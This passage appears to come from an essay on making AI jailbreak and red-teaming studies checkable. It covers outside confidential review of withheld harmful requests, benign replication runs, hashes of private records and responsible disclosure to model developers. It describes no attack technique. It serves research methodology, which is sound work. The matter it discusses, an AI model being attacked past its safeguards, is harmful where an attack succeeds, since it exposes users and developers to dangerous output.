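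Withholding the requests is a bigger problem, because readers then can't check whether they are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues needed the public text of Chu and colleagues' 160 "harmful" requests to discover that many were harmless. If the requests are too dangerous to publish, somebody outside the team should read them in confidence and report how many clearly break the stated policy. The same person could check a sample of the responses against the judge's verdicts. Some scoring rubrics also need a confidential outside check, because a list of the technical terms expected in a good answer could itself help an attacker.

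Authors can also run the whole comparison on harmless tasks, such as the chemistry tasks that Kaunismaa and colleagues used, and publish everything from that run. Other researchers could then repeat the run and find a badly tuned baseline or a judge that favours long answers. Repeating it wouldn't confirm the score on the dangerous tasks, but faults in the shared code and procedure would probably affect both sets of tasks.

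Authors can publish a cryptographic hash of the files that stay private. This is a short string computed from the files that changes if anyone edits them, so a reviewer who gets access later can confirm that they are the original records. If the attack works on a commercial model, the authors can tell the developer first and name the model once it has been fixed. They should then give the exact version and the test dates, because the name may by then refer to a different model.
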